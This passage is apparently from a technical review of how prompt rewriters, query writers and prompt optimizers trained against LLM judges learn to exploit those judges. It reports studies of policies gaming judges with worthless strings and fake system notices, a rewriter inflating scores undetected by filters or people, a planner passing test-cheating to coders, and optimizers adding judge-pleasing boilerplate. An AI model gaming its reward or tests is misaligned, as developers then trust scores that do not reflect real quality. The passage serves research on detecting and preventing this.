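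Two studies suggest which documents those might be. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models a yes-or-no question with one paragraph supporting each side, and counted how often they adopted each paragraph's answer. When asked whether a paragraph was persuasive, the models gave replies that correlated little with those choices. A developer therefore can't learn much by asking the downstream model what sways it, but a reranker could learn it from scores. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models gave more weight to paraphrases of the same evidence than to independent sources. One inference is that a reranker could exploit this by selecting several versions of one claim, which would lead to a firm answer and, with a judge that favors confidence, a high score.

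**Copying.** The last route is open when part of the reward depends directly on *u*. The judge for the LinkedIn query writer reads each query, so Liu and colleagues added a fixed rule that detects copied sequences of six words. In *SAGE* (2025), the reward was based on search results instead. The retriever already did well with the original query, so the rewriter learned to return it unchanged. *SAGE* added a fixed penalty, but only for exact copies, so changing a single word would avoid it. Some rewriters can use both kinds of route. *TAPR* (2026) trains a prompt rewriter with GRPO on the average score of two judges, plus a separate reward for the quality of the prompt itself.

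### Which loophole training finds first

Lyu and colleagues tested whether a developer can predict, before training, which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit. Their setup was simpler than a pipeline because the policy answered mathematics problems itself, with no upstream component. Even so, the study gives the clearest evidence so far on how training selects among several loopholes.

Their argument starts from the fact that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. They call the first rate propensity and measure the second as the judge's false-positive rate (FPR). The product is the pattern's exposure:

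exposure = *N* × propensity × FPR

*N* is the number of responses in each training step, here 256 (32 problems with eight responses each). If a policy writes a pattern in 4% of its responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the pattern earns about 6.1 rewards per step at the start of training. If the policy writes another pattern in only 0.3% of its responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, that pattern earns about 0.7, though it would look more dangerous than the first in a test of the judge alone.

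The study covered 14 kinds of worthless answer. Thirteen came from the checker study by Huang and colleagues described earlier, and they included lone symbols, gibberish, fake system notices and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. The last was a reasoning opener such as "Thought process:". To measure FPR, the researchers submitted each kind to every judge on 471 problems, using one fixed string for most kinds and a fresh random string each time for gibberish. To measure propensity, they sampled the starting policy 4,000 times per set of problems, which is about 5% of the number of responses in one training run.

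The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rarely wrote such answers by itself, with only 19 of 174,760 responses matching any pattern. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples, mostly its own correct solutions, with some replaced by the worthless strings. They made three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This varied how often the policy wrote each pattern while the judge's false positive rate stayed fixed.

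They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges. The main comparison used four of the judges in 24 runs across easy and hard problems. Nine runs on hard problems used the other three judges to test whether the results carried over. The last three runs used a policy without the worthless strings. The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 runs, all on hard problems with the strings added.

In all 12 runs, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest FPR in only six runs and the highest propensity in only two, and in five it had neither. FPR alone was still informative across the 24 main runs. A randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher FPR than an unexploited one about 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure and 85% for propensity. Exposure is most useful for predicting which of several dangerous patterns will be exploited first.

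Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation will start. The onset step was close to inversely proportional to exposure, and the researchers fitted log *t* = 5.64 − 1.03 log(exposure), where *t* is the onset step and the logarithms are natural. For the two patterns in the example above, the fit gives onset at about step 43 and step 410. The runs lasted 300 steps, so the second pattern would probably not have taken hold before they ended.

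In the 36 runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. On hard problems, it exploited its judge in 12 of the 13 runs where some pattern reached that level. The threshold came from the main runs, so it fits them by design, but it also correctly predicted whether the policy would exploit the judge in eight of the nine runs with the other three judges.

The results also help explain why the policy of Huang and colleagues exploited only the fine-tuned checker, although the original accepted lone symbols almost as often when averaged over many strings. For an opening brace, Lyu and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 63% for the fine-tuned checker and 13% for the original. On hard problems, their policies exploited the fine-tuned checker in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned checker was also more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers.

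Six further runs used a milder treatment, with only two patterns making up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, an opening brace had a propensity of about 2.5% and an FPR of 69%, for an exposure of 4.3. "Thought process:" had a higher FPR, 86%, but a propensity of only 0.7%, for an exposure of 1.5. The policy exploited the brace first, at step 40. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first, and the exploitation began within the predicted time window, though before its center.

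Exposure did not predict what happened later. In six runs, a second pattern took hold after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more readily. In one of these runs, "Thought process:" took hold ten steps after the brace. A developer who stops a run and blocks the first exploit may therefore soon face another exploit.

### Why hard problems mattered

The researchers called a problem hard if the policy had solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and easy if it had solved it five to seven times. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard set but not on the easy one, and no pair showed the reverse.

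The explanation may lie in GRPO's division by the spread of the group's rewards. In a group of eight responses where the judge accepts a share *q*, each accepted response has this advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it:

advantage = √(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*))

An accepted answer's advantage is √3.5, or about 1.87, when *q* = 0.20, and about 0.69 when *q* = 0.65. These are typical acceptance rates for the hard and easy sets, although a group of eight can't have exactly either one. On a hard problem, an accepted worthless answer is often one of the few successes in its group, so training reinforces it about 2.7 times as strongly as on an easy problem, where most of the group also succeeds.

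Rejected responses widen the difference, because they have a negative advantage. Averaged over both outcomes, a pattern's expected advantage is proportional to (FPR − *q*)/√(*q*(1 − *q*)). A pattern with an FPR of 60% has a positive expected advantage at *q* = 0.20 but a slightly negative one at *q* = 0.65, where the policy does better by attempting the problem. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this quantity by propensity, and the product separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did, 99% of the time in the main runs. It could rank high-exposure patterns low on easy problems, where the policy did not end up exploiting them.

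Leaving out the division by the spread, as some versions of GRPO do, would only partly close the gap, because the advantage would then be 1 − *q*, or 0.80 against 0.35. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, which weakens the comparison. The acceptance rates differed just as clearly among problems from one source, but the researchers did not train on that source alone.

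### What happened when one loophole was blocked

A developer who finds a loophole may add a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four of the main runs and automatically rejecting one pattern in each. They chose runs in which exposure and FPR predicted different outcomes, and recorded their predictions before starting the repeats.

In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false positive rate, but the policy had been exploiting a different pattern and did so again. In the other two they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited another, starting only 10 steps later than the original onset in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

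Exposure predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of the four runs, while FPR predicted it in none. In the fourth run, a fake system notice had the highest exposure, but the policy first exploited the pattern ranked third. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time, but it already accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary responses, so the notice gave almost no advantage. This result fits the explanation based on advantage.

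### How far the exposure results reach

All of this evidence comes from one small policy, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The detectors covered only the 14 known patterns, and a larger policy might learn others. The 12 runs with exploitation started from three fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent. Including the masked and milder runs raises the total without adding other kinds of task.

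The study's main limitation is that the researchers planted the patterns. In the main runs, they replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples with worthless strings, and the three runs without these strings showed no exploitation. The study therefore shows which loophole training favors when several are available, but gives little evidence of how often an ordinary policy finds one. Policies can find loopholes without planted patterns, as in the collapsed training runs described earlier.

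Most of the judges were also small. Of the two newest models tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted an opening brace on 85% of problems but accepted almost no other string. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no string on more than 1.5% of problems, so the researchers did not train against it. The study did not test preferences for style, such as headings.

### Adding the frozen model

In a pipeline, an upstream component can ask for a worthless answer, but the frozen model has to write it. Exposure then needs a third factor:

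pipeline exposure = *N* × propensity × compliance × FPR

Propensity is now how often the component asks for the pattern, and compliance is the chance that the frozen model carries out the request. This extension is an inference from the published formula, and nobody has tested it on a trained pipeline.

If the frozen model complies 5% of the time, the earlier pattern with a propensity of 4% and an FPR of 60% earns about 0.3 rewards per step instead of 6.1. But low compliance only slows the learning. If the frozen model answers normally whenever it ignores the instruction, and the judge accepts those answers at the usual rate *q*, the instruction's average acceptance rate is higher than *q* by compliance × (FPR − *q*). This gain is small, but it is positive whenever the judge accepts the pattern more often than a normal answer. Compliance also isn't fixed, because it depends on the instruction's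 wording, and training reinforces wordings that the frozen model follows.

The closest measurements come from coding, with rewards from software tests rather than an LLM judge. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, took a model that had learned to cheat on software tests and used it as a planner for other, frozen models. About 72% of its plans told the coder to cheat. With a single attempt, the lowest rate of successful cheating was 0.2% of problems (Claude Opus 5) and the highest was 16% (Llama 3.3 70B). When the coder could retry and the planner could revise its plan after each failure, the figures rose to 2% and 41%, partly because there were more attempts. These rates reflect both willingness and ability, since a coder may try to cheat and fail. Still, they show that a frozen model can keep most instructions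 to cheat from succeeding, and that the share varies widely between models.

A frozen model is most likely to block a loophole when exploiting it requires an answer the model would rarely write. An instruction to reply with a single brace, produce gibberish or insert a fake notice to the judge conflicts with how the model usually responds, and perhaps with its safety training. The model may also be unable to carry out a complicated trick.

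The frozen model offers little protection when the exploit looks like a normal request. Users legitimately ask for headings, confident wording and extra length, so compliance is close to 1. The frozen model also offers little protection when the component supplies a false answer or one-sided documents and the model relies on them. When the judge scores *u* directly, the frozen model can't block anything. Exploitation in a pipeline will therefore probably look more like a gradual change in style or content than like the collapse into single characters.

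Many judges also give graded scores instead of a yes or no. FPR then has no direct equivalent, and the effect on training depends on how much the pattern raises an answer's score relative to the rest of the group. Even a small bias can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores. If four answers score 7, 7, 7 and 8, the last has an advantage of 1.5, even if it earned the extra point only for its headings. If four answers score 3, 5, 7 and 9 because their quality really differs, the best has an advantage of only 1.16.

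A strong frozen model may often produce the first situation, since it can write a good answer from almost any prompt, which leaves the judge little but style to tell the answers apart. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues raise the related concern that a frozen model too weak or too capable for the task gives the rewriter little useful feedback, which can push it to exploit the quirks of a particular model. So during training they switched to a weaker frozen model when every rewrite of a problem led to a correct answer, and to a stronger one when every rewrite failed.

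## Prompt rewriters trained by reinforcement learning

Alazraki and colleagues report the clearest published case of a trained prompt rewriter exploiting an LLM judge. They trained a small model to write instructions for a frozen model, rewarding it only with the judge's score for the resulting answer. The scores rose in all three pipelines they built, but the answers were no more accurate, and people who rated them without knowing their origin gave almost the same marks with and without the rewriter.

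### The experiment

The rewriter writes a preamble for each question, a frozen model uses it to answer, and the judge critiques the answer before scoring it from 1 to 10. All three pipelines used Cohere's 104-billion-parameter Command R+ as the judge. In one pipeline, Cohere's small Command R7B wrote preambles for a frozen copy of the same model. In another, it wrote them for the 35-billion-parameter Command R. In the third, Llama 3.1 8B wrote them for Llama 3.1 70B.

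The training questions came from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 questions on many subjects. The test questions came from MT-Bench, which has 160 questions in two-turn conversations, spread evenly over eight areas such as writing, mathematics and coding. The same judge scored the test answers, so higher test scores alone can't rule out exploitation. Calls to the judge cost about $500 for the longest training run.

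In early trials, the rewriter tended to answer the question itself instead of giving advice, the answer-supplying route described in the previous section, so the team instructed it never to hint at the answer.

### The pairwise loss

For a question *x*, the rewriter π writes two preambles, *u* and *u*′, which lead to the answers *y* and *y*′. Training minimizes this loss:

*L* = [*R*(*x*, *y*) − *R*(*x*, *y*′) − β(ln(π(*u*)/π₀(*u*)) − ln(π(*u*′)/π₀(*u*′)))]²

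*R* is the judge's score. π(*u*) is the probability that the rewriter now assigns to a preamble *u* for this question, and π₀(*u*) is the probability it assigned before training.

The first two terms are the gap between the two scores. Each logarithm measures how much training has changed one preamble's probability, so the difference between the logarithms measures how far training has shifted the rewriter toward *u* and away from *u*′. The constant β converts that shift into points on the judge's scale, and the loss is zero when the result equals the score gap.

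Suppose β is 1 and the answers score 8 and 6. The loss reaches zero when the odds of writing the first preamble over the second are *e*², or about 7.4, times what they were before training. Training moves the odds toward that level from either direction. With β at 0.5, the same gap in scores raises the target to about 55 times the original odds. A small β lets the rewriter move far from ordinary prose, and Alazraki and colleagues kept it small because nobody needed to read the preambles.

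If training minimized the average loss for every pair, the rewriter's probabilities would follow this rule:

π(*u*) ∝ π₀(*u*) exp(*R̄*(*u*)/β)

Here *R̄*(*u*) is the average score of the answers that preamble *u* leads to. Under this rule, a point of score that comes from the judge's bias raises a preamble's probability as much as a point that comes from quality. Unlike GRPO, this method doesn't divide by the spread of the scores, so it doesn't magnify a small bias when the answers are otherwise equally good.

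### Scores and gold measures

The table sets the training judge's scores on MT-Bench beside the two gold measures. The judge's scores are averages over five runs.

| Measure | Frozen model | Without preambles | With preambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge (1–10) | Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.93 |
| Training judge (1–10) | Command R | 7.83 | 8.18 |
| Training judge (1–10) | Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 8.22 |
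| Blind human ratings (1–10) | Command R7B | 6.22 | 6.24 |
| Exact-match accuracy, mathematics and reasoning | All three, pooled | 45.9% | 44.2% |

Llama's gain is the least certain (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.59). The team had tuned the training settings only on the Command R7B pipeline, which may partly explain why that pipeline gained most. On the second question in each MT-Bench conversation, the model has to revise its first answer, a task that UltraFeedback hardly covers. Gains on these second questions (0.67, 0.35 and 0.24) were still about as large as those on first questions, or larger.

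Machine-learning experts scored Command R7B's answers in all eight areas and also labelled them. With preambles, they labelled 113 answers "Good" and 73 "Poor", against 118 and 72 without. Before training, the judge scored answers about a point higher than the experts did, and afterwards the gap was 1.7 points. Because the ratings vary widely, a rough calculation that treats the 240 ratings of each version as independent gives a margin of error of about half a point either way. The human result is therefore only just distinguishable from the judge's gain of 0.64. The accuracy figures differ by about two answers in 120, so they show no real change.

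The published comparisons test the trained rewriter against no preamble, but not against the same rewriter before training. Any sensible advice in the prompt might have raised the scores a little, so some of the gain may not come from training. The team did find that random strings of characters had no such effect.

### Which answers gained

Most of the increase came from a few kinds of question. The table shows the change in the judge's average score for each frozen model.

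| Area | Command R7B | Command R | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +3.08 | +1.17 | −0.25 |
| Reasoning | +0.64 | +0.71 | +1.45 |
| Coding | +1.16 | +0.41 | −0.21 |
| Average of the other five | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.06 |

Mathematics accounted for 60% of Command R7B's gain, and reasoning accounted for more than Llama's entire net gain. The other five areas had little room to improve because their scores started at 8.5 or above.

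The rise of three points in mathematics is surprising because the judge had the correct answers to those questions. Either the judge gave much more credit to wrong answers, or Command R7B answered more questions correctly. The accuracy figure can't fully exclude a real improvement, since it pools three models and two areas, and losses in five of the six groups could offset a gain in the other. A real improvement of three points in one area out of eight would have raised the overall human rating by almost 0.4, which is within that study's margin of error. Separate accuracy figures for each model and area would show which explanation is right, without a new experiment.

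Most of the gain did not depend on the individual question. When the rewriter had to write general advice without seeing the question, the three pipelines still scored 7.76, 8.14 and 8.19, which preserved 73% to 89% of the original gains. This fits the earlier argument that training favors instructions that help a little on every input.

### Other models, other judges and another benchmark

The preambles also raised scores for frozen models that the rewriter had not trained with. Llama 3.1 70B scored 8.21 with preambles from the rewriter trained with Command R7B, almost the same as with preambles from its own rewriter. The reverse combination was the weakest, with preambles from the Llama pipeline raising Command R7B's score only from 7.29 to 7.40.

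Alazraki and colleagues then had three unseen judges score Command R7B's answers. The average score rose from 7.58 to 8.07 with GPT-3.5 as judge, from 6.40 to 6.71 with GPT-4o-mini, and from 9.02 to 9.44 with Claude Haiku. Higher scores from all three judges could reflect a shared bias or a real improvement, but the human ratings make a shared bias more likely.

For comparison, the team tested five earlier attacks that edit a finished answer. These pad it, claim that most people like it, add an invented citation, show it followed by a polished version, or append a short learned phrase. With the training judge, the best of them gave Command R7B a score of 7.61, below the preambles' 7.93, though the learned phrase did almost as well as the preambles on Llama (8.17 against 8.22). With the unseen judges, these attacks lowered the score in 13 of 15 cases, while the preambles never lowered it.

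The last transfer test used Arena-Hard, a different set of questions with scores from 0 to 100. The training judge's score for Command R7B rose from 58.3 to 61.8. The score from GPT-4, the benchmark's usual judge, rose from 27.6 to 28.8, which is within the variation between runs. The test therefore doesn't establish that the gains transfer when both the benchmark and the judge are new.

### Whether a reader could notice

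The team tried to detect the altered answers with a filter based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The filter flags an answer if the perplexity of any run of ten tokens exceeds a threshold, set so that the filter flags at most 5% of ordinary answers. It missed 90% of the answers written with preambles but only 4% of those with the learned phrase, which looks out of place in normal prose.

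Sixteen people did no better when they labelled individual answers as attacked or not, although they knew about all six attacks. They flagged 14% of the answers written with preambles and 12% of ordinary ones, a difference of one answer if the sample of 400 was divided evenly among the seven conditions. They flagged 49% of the padded answers and at least 95% of those from the other four attacks.

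Both tests used only the answers. A developer who accidentally trained a rewriter to behave this way could also read its prompts, but that would help only in some cases. The Command preambles mostly read like reasonable plans for an answer. The Llama preambles raised the scores even though they repeated the same phrases over and over and turned into meaningless characters when there was no question to work from.

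### Does layout explain the higher scores?

Alazraki and colleagues suggest that better layout may be the only cause of the higher scores in mathematics and reasoning. With preambles, the answers usually set out the argument in separate paragraphs with explanatory headings. In one of their examples, Command R7B has to find the area of a triangle, which is 3. It answers 7 without a preamble and 10 with one. Both answers are wrong, but the second is arranged in numbered steps with bold headings.

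Soumik's layout tests make this plausible, since most judges preferred markdown to the same content in plain prose. Length alone is a poor explanation, because padding barely changed the training judge's score for Command R7B (7.31 against 7.29) and lowered the score from every unseen judge. The gains also came mostly on questions that suit numbered steps, although those questions had the lowest scores to begin with.

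Other results fit less well. Llama's mathematics and coding scores fell. When the team gave the Command R7B rewriter neither a question nor an instruction, its pipeline still scored 7.70, although the published example of such a preamble covers an unrelated subject and asks for no particular layout. Perhaps the frozen model imitates the preamble's tone or structure, but nobody has shown this. The preambles may also have led to fuller reasoning that earned partial credit, or to more confident wording. Steps, headings and explanations tend to appear together, so reading a few examples can't separate their effects.

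Three tests could help explain the gain without training another rewriter. The first would remove the headings and numbering from the altered answers, leave the words alone, and have the judge score them again. The second would add the same formatting to the ordinary answers. If layout is the whole cause, the gain should disappear in the first test and reappear in the second. The third would give Command R7B a single handwritten instruction asking for labelled steps. If that brought its score close to 7.93, training would have found little that a person couldn't have guessed.

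### Evidence from newer judges

All the judges in this experiment are from 2024 or earlier. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication with newer judges, so the size of the effect on a current judge is unknown. Indirect evidence from three 2026 studies suggests it would be smaller.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested whether formatting could lead judges to prefer wrong answers. In pairs of answers to grade-school mathematics problems, they gave the wrong answer professional formatting, with equations and step headings, and reduced the correct one to plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer in 97.6% of 500 pairs, gpt-oss-120b in 95.2% and Gemma 4 26B in 91.2%. So formatting rarely makes these judges prefer a wrong answer, at least on problems easy enough for them to check.

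This is consistent with Soumik's findings, because a judge can put correctness first and still use layout to choose between equally good answers. A prompt rewriter can exploit the judge mostly through this use of layout, because the two answers being compared are often both right or both wrong, as in the triangle example.

The same three judges did much worse when a wrong answer cited made-up studies and institutions, choosing the correct answer in 78.8%, 71.2% and 51.0% of cases. With such a judge, a rewriter might gain more by asking for citations than for headings. Lukassen and colleagues found nearly the opposite, as the judges of 2026 tended to mark down invented citations. The effect probably depends on how convincing the citation is and whether the judge can check the claim.

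*QEDBENCH* (2026) measured the correlation between the density of mathematical notation in university-level proofs and the scores judges gave them. It was 0.17 for Qwen 2.5 Max, 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick, and indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.2 Pro. Even for the first two judges, notation density accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores. These correlations also don't show that notation itself raises scores, because a good proof may need more notation than a bad one.

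*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) offers the most direct comparison between an old judge and a new one. The team trained models to write human-like conversation, with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge. The models learned to write far too much, repeat earlier turns word for word, and offer several possible replies in parentheses. When the team filtered out some of these habits and added a reward based on length, others appeared. All of the exploits worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, which the team had not used for training because of its cost. The study gives no figures for this, and its models wrote the judged text themselves, without a frozen model in between. It shows only that exploits learned from a weaker judge work less well on a stronger one. A rewriter trained directly on Claude's scores might find different exploits.

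### PRewrite: rewards from known answers

Developers also train prompt rewriters for ordinary use. *PRewrite* (Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues, 2024), an early example, used no LLM judge. It trained Google's PaLM 2-S to turn a basic instruction into a better one for a frozen model, and based the reward on comparing the frozen model's output with known answers. Training produced one fixed instruction for each dataset.

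The improvements were large where the original instruction was poor. On GSM8K, where the original instruction was little more than the word "SOLUTION", accuracy rose from 29.9% to 52.0%. With a larger frozen model and a search over ten candidate instructions, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 83.8%. Accuracy is itself the gold measure, so exploitation in the sense used here can hardly occur, but the rewriter can still learn quirks of the metric. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the reward required an exact match, and the new instruction limited answers to 15 words. Some of the improvement there probably came from shortening correct answers that had been too wordy to match.

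Kong and colleagues also tried less direct rewards. The table shows how accurate the frozen model was after training with each of them.

| Reward | News topics (%) | Film-review sentiment (%) | Natural Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original instruction) | 76.9 | 96.3 | 24.1 |
| Accuracy or exact match | 84.5 | 96.5 | 29.3 |
| Word overlap with the answer (F1) | 84.5 | 96.6 | 30.6 |
| Perplexity of the correct answer | 60.1 | 95.8 | 12.7 |
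| Perplexity and F1 together | 84.2 | 96.5 | 32.3 |

The perplexity reward measures how well the frozen model predicts the correct answer after reading the instruction. Training the rewriter on this reward made the frozen model less accurate than it was with the original instruction, and halved its accuracy on Natural Questions. The results don't include perplexity scores, so it is unclear whether the rewriter exploited the reward or failed to learn. In either case, an indirect reward did harm without any LLM judge, and adding a little direct evidence fixed the problem.

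### TAPR: rewards from judges

*TAPR* extends this approach to tasks where exact matching works badly. A small rewriter, either Phi-4-mini or Llama 3.2 3B, writes an instruction for the frozen Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the reward depends on the frozen model's output. Judges check whether factual answers agree with a reference answer, and a program checks the last whole number in arithmetic answers. The other half is a judge's score from 0 to 5 for the instruction, based on whether it keeps the original meaning and follows common advice on writing prompts.

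On Natural Questions, accuracy according to the judge rose from 56.3% with the original instruction to 59.2% with the trained Phi-4-mini rewriter and 62.2% with the trained Llama rewriter. *TAPR* also tested the untrained rewriters, a control that Alazraki and colleagues left out. Accuracy was 48.8% with the untrained Phi-4-mini and 58.3% with the untrained Llama, so training did raise accuracy as the judge measured it.

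To guard against judge errors, the team averaged the scores of two training judges, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, and randomized the order of answers in comparisons. They also checked 100 verdicts on Natural Questions internally and found one mistake. But they didn't use a held-out judge or blind human ratings. Only GPT-4o-mini scored the final outputs, and it had supplied part of the training reward. Averaging also can't remove a bias that both judges share. Alazraki and colleagues even expected training on several judges to help their attack work on new ones.

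The summarization results show why an independent measure would have helped. GPT-4o-mini scored the summaries from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The table compares the trained rewriters with the untrained ones.

| Texts | Rewriter | Score, untrained | Score, trained | Comparisons won by trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-4-mini | 3.77 | 3.78 | 41% |
| News articles | Llama 3.2 3B | 3.79 | 3.44 | 67% |
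| Scientific papers | Phi-4-mini | 3.80 | 3.71 | 84% |
| Scientific papers | Llama 3.2 3B | 3.75 | 3.11 | 51% |

The two methods disagree in every row. Training Llama on news articles lowered the score by 0.36 points, yet the same judge preferred the resulting summaries two times out of three. It preferred them 94% of the time when they came second, but 39% when they came first. The judge is too inconsistent to show whether training improved the summaries, let alone whether it exploited the judge.

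For factual questions, the team did report measures that need no judge. Exact matching was useless because the frozen model answered in sentences, which almost never matched the reference answers. Word overlap (F1) fell from 0.09 with the original instruction to 0.06 with either trained rewriter, while the judge's accuracy figure rose. This could reflect exploitation, but it could also arise because the new instructions ask for explanations or evidence, and extra words lower F1 even when the answer is right. Training raised both measures relative to the untrained rewriters, whose F1 was 0.02 and 0.03. Counting how many outputs contain the reference answer would have been a better check and easy to run.

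The half of the reward that concerns the instruction is the most open to exploitation, because the judge scores the rewriter's output directly, with no frozen model in between. The team acknowledges that much of the rise in reward may come from satisfying these criteria without doing the task better. Without this half, the instructions barely changed during training, and accuracy on Natural Questions was 57.2% instead of 59.2%. This half was also meant to keep the rewriter on topic, but it didn't always do so. One training run on news articles ended with an instruction to tell a family-friendly joke about technology or everyday life, and the frozen model told jokes instead of summarizing the news.

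The best evidence of real improvement comes from arithmetic, where a program checks the answers. With Llama 3.1 8B as the frozen model, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 82.4% to 83.6%, which could be chance in a single run on about 1,000 problems. With GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 77.6% to 86.4%. That gain is too large to be chance, but the program reads only the last whole number, so some of the gain may come from instructions that make the model finish with its answer.

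## Prompts improved by a judge's written feedback

A trained rewriter learns only from the judge's scores, but prompt optimization can also use its written comments, which another model turns into changes to the prompt. Studies of this method report large gains in judges' scores, but few checked independently whether the answers improved.

### One round of the loop

Suppose the gardening assistant starts with the fixed prompt "Answer the user's gardening question." A typical round of optimization has five steps:

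1. The frozen downstream model uses the prompt to answer a batch of example questions.
2. A judge scores the answers and comments on the weak ones.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the weak answers and the comments, and describes what is wrong with the prompt.
4. The same model or another one revises the prompt, often in several versions.
5. The program tests the new versions on more questions and keeps the one with the best average score.

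If the judge comments that an answer doesn't explain how to tell overwatering from cold, the new prompt may ask for that explanation, which improves the advice. The new prompt may also ask for headings because the judge commented that an answer was hard to scan, and every later user then gets them.

A single comment can put such a request into the prompt, so a low propensity probably gives less protection here than in reinforcement learning.

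### ProTeGi, TextGrad and GEPA

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced an early version of the loop, called ProTeGi, in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. ProTeGi collects the model's errors in small groups and has a language model write several criticisms of the prompt for each group. It then has the language model edit the prompt to address each criticism and paraphrase the edited prompts. The best four prompts go on to the next round.

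Testing every candidate on all the data would cost too much, so ProTeGi spends more tests on promising ones. Under one of its selection rules, the next prompt to test is the one with the highest value of

*Q* + *c*√(ln *t* / *N*)

*Q* is the prompt's average score so far, *N* is the number of examples it has run on, and *t* counts the testing steps. The constant *c* controls how strongly the rule favors prompts that have run on few examples.

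*TextGrad* (2024) extends the idea to pipelines with several steps. It starts with criticism of the final result and works backward. For each earlier piece of text, a model writes feedback based on what that text led to and how that later text was criticized. A complaint about the final answer can thus become advice for the prompt of a query writer two steps earlier.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) differs mainly in how it chooses which prompt to revise. A model reads a full record of a run, including the reasoning of the component whose prompt is being revised, the score and any text the scoring process produced. It then rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher than the old one on a small batch, GEPA tests it on a validation set and adds it to a pool.

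GEPA picks the prompt to revise at random from those that have the top score on at least one validation example, after discarding any that another prompt matches or beats on every example. A prompt's chance of being picked is proportional to the number of examples on which it leads, so GEPA doesn't always revise the prompt with the best average. If prompts A, B and C lead on 12, 5 and 3 of 20 examples, GEPA revises A 60% of the time and C 15% of the time. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the best average.

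This rule helped in tests with Qwen3 8B on four tasks, where GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when it always revised the best prompt and 5.1 with a beam search like ProTeGi's. With a biased judge, the same rule could also keep a prompt in the pool because that prompt exploits the judge on a few questions.

GEPA also uses fewer runs of the system than reinforcement learning. On six tasks, it raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9 with about 3,900 runs per task. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reached 48.9 with 24,000, although it did better than GEPA on one set of competition mathematics problems.

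### Where the judge's preferences enter

A judge can affect the critique, the selection or both. ProTeGi's first tests used human labels instead. The tasks were to classify text as, for example, hate speech or sarcasm, and the labels determined which answers were errors and which prompts were kept. A model wrote the criticisms, but a bad suggestion was kept only if it improved agreement with the labels.

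If a judge writes the critique and a reliable measure does the selection, the judge's preferences can still shape the prompt in ways that don't affect that measure. For example, a request for headings survives if it doesn't lower accuracy. If the judge only selects, the loop has to find the judge's preferences by trial and error, much as reinforcement learning does. If the judge does both, it suggests a change in its comments and then favors that change in its scores.

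*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes prompt-optimization loops that Wahi ran in production for contract and compliance review. In one case, the judge checked whether an agent's explanation of a defect matched a human reviewer's. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of terms the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change.

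This is the most direct report of exploitation by prompt optimization, because it includes a measure that didn't depend on the judge's assessment of the explanations. However, it is a brief account of one incident. The compliance test sets had at most 19 cases, and with so few, the two percentages must be based on different numbers of explanations. The rise is probably too large to be chance, but its exact size means little.

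An exploit in a saved prompt affects every later request, as Wahi points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). People can compare the prompt with earlier versions and restore an old one, but reading it may not reveal its effects. Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated this by rewarding GEPA for making a model fail. GEPA inserted trivia about honey and the Nile into an otherwise ordinary instruction, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition problems fell from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder from the formatting rule instead of filling in its answer.

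Outsiders can also corrupt these loops by planting false feedback, as Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues showed in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025).

### A lenient and a strict judge on law exams

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of how the choice of judge affects the prompt, in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*. They optimized prompts for four frozen models and two judges, using LEXam, a collection of questions from Swiss university law exams in German and English. Qwen3-32B was the lenient judge and DeepSeek-V3 the strict one, but the gap was modest. With LEXam's original prompt, Qwen3-32B's average scores were 1.3 to 6.4 points higher out of 100.

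The team adapted ProTeGi to graded scores. An answer counted as a failure if it scored lower than the original prompt's answer to the same question. The model under test then used the judge's feedback to criticize and revise its own prompt. Each of six rounds used 60 questions to find weaknesses and 240 others to choose the best prompt. The judge therefore identified the failures, supplied feedback on them and selected the best prompt.

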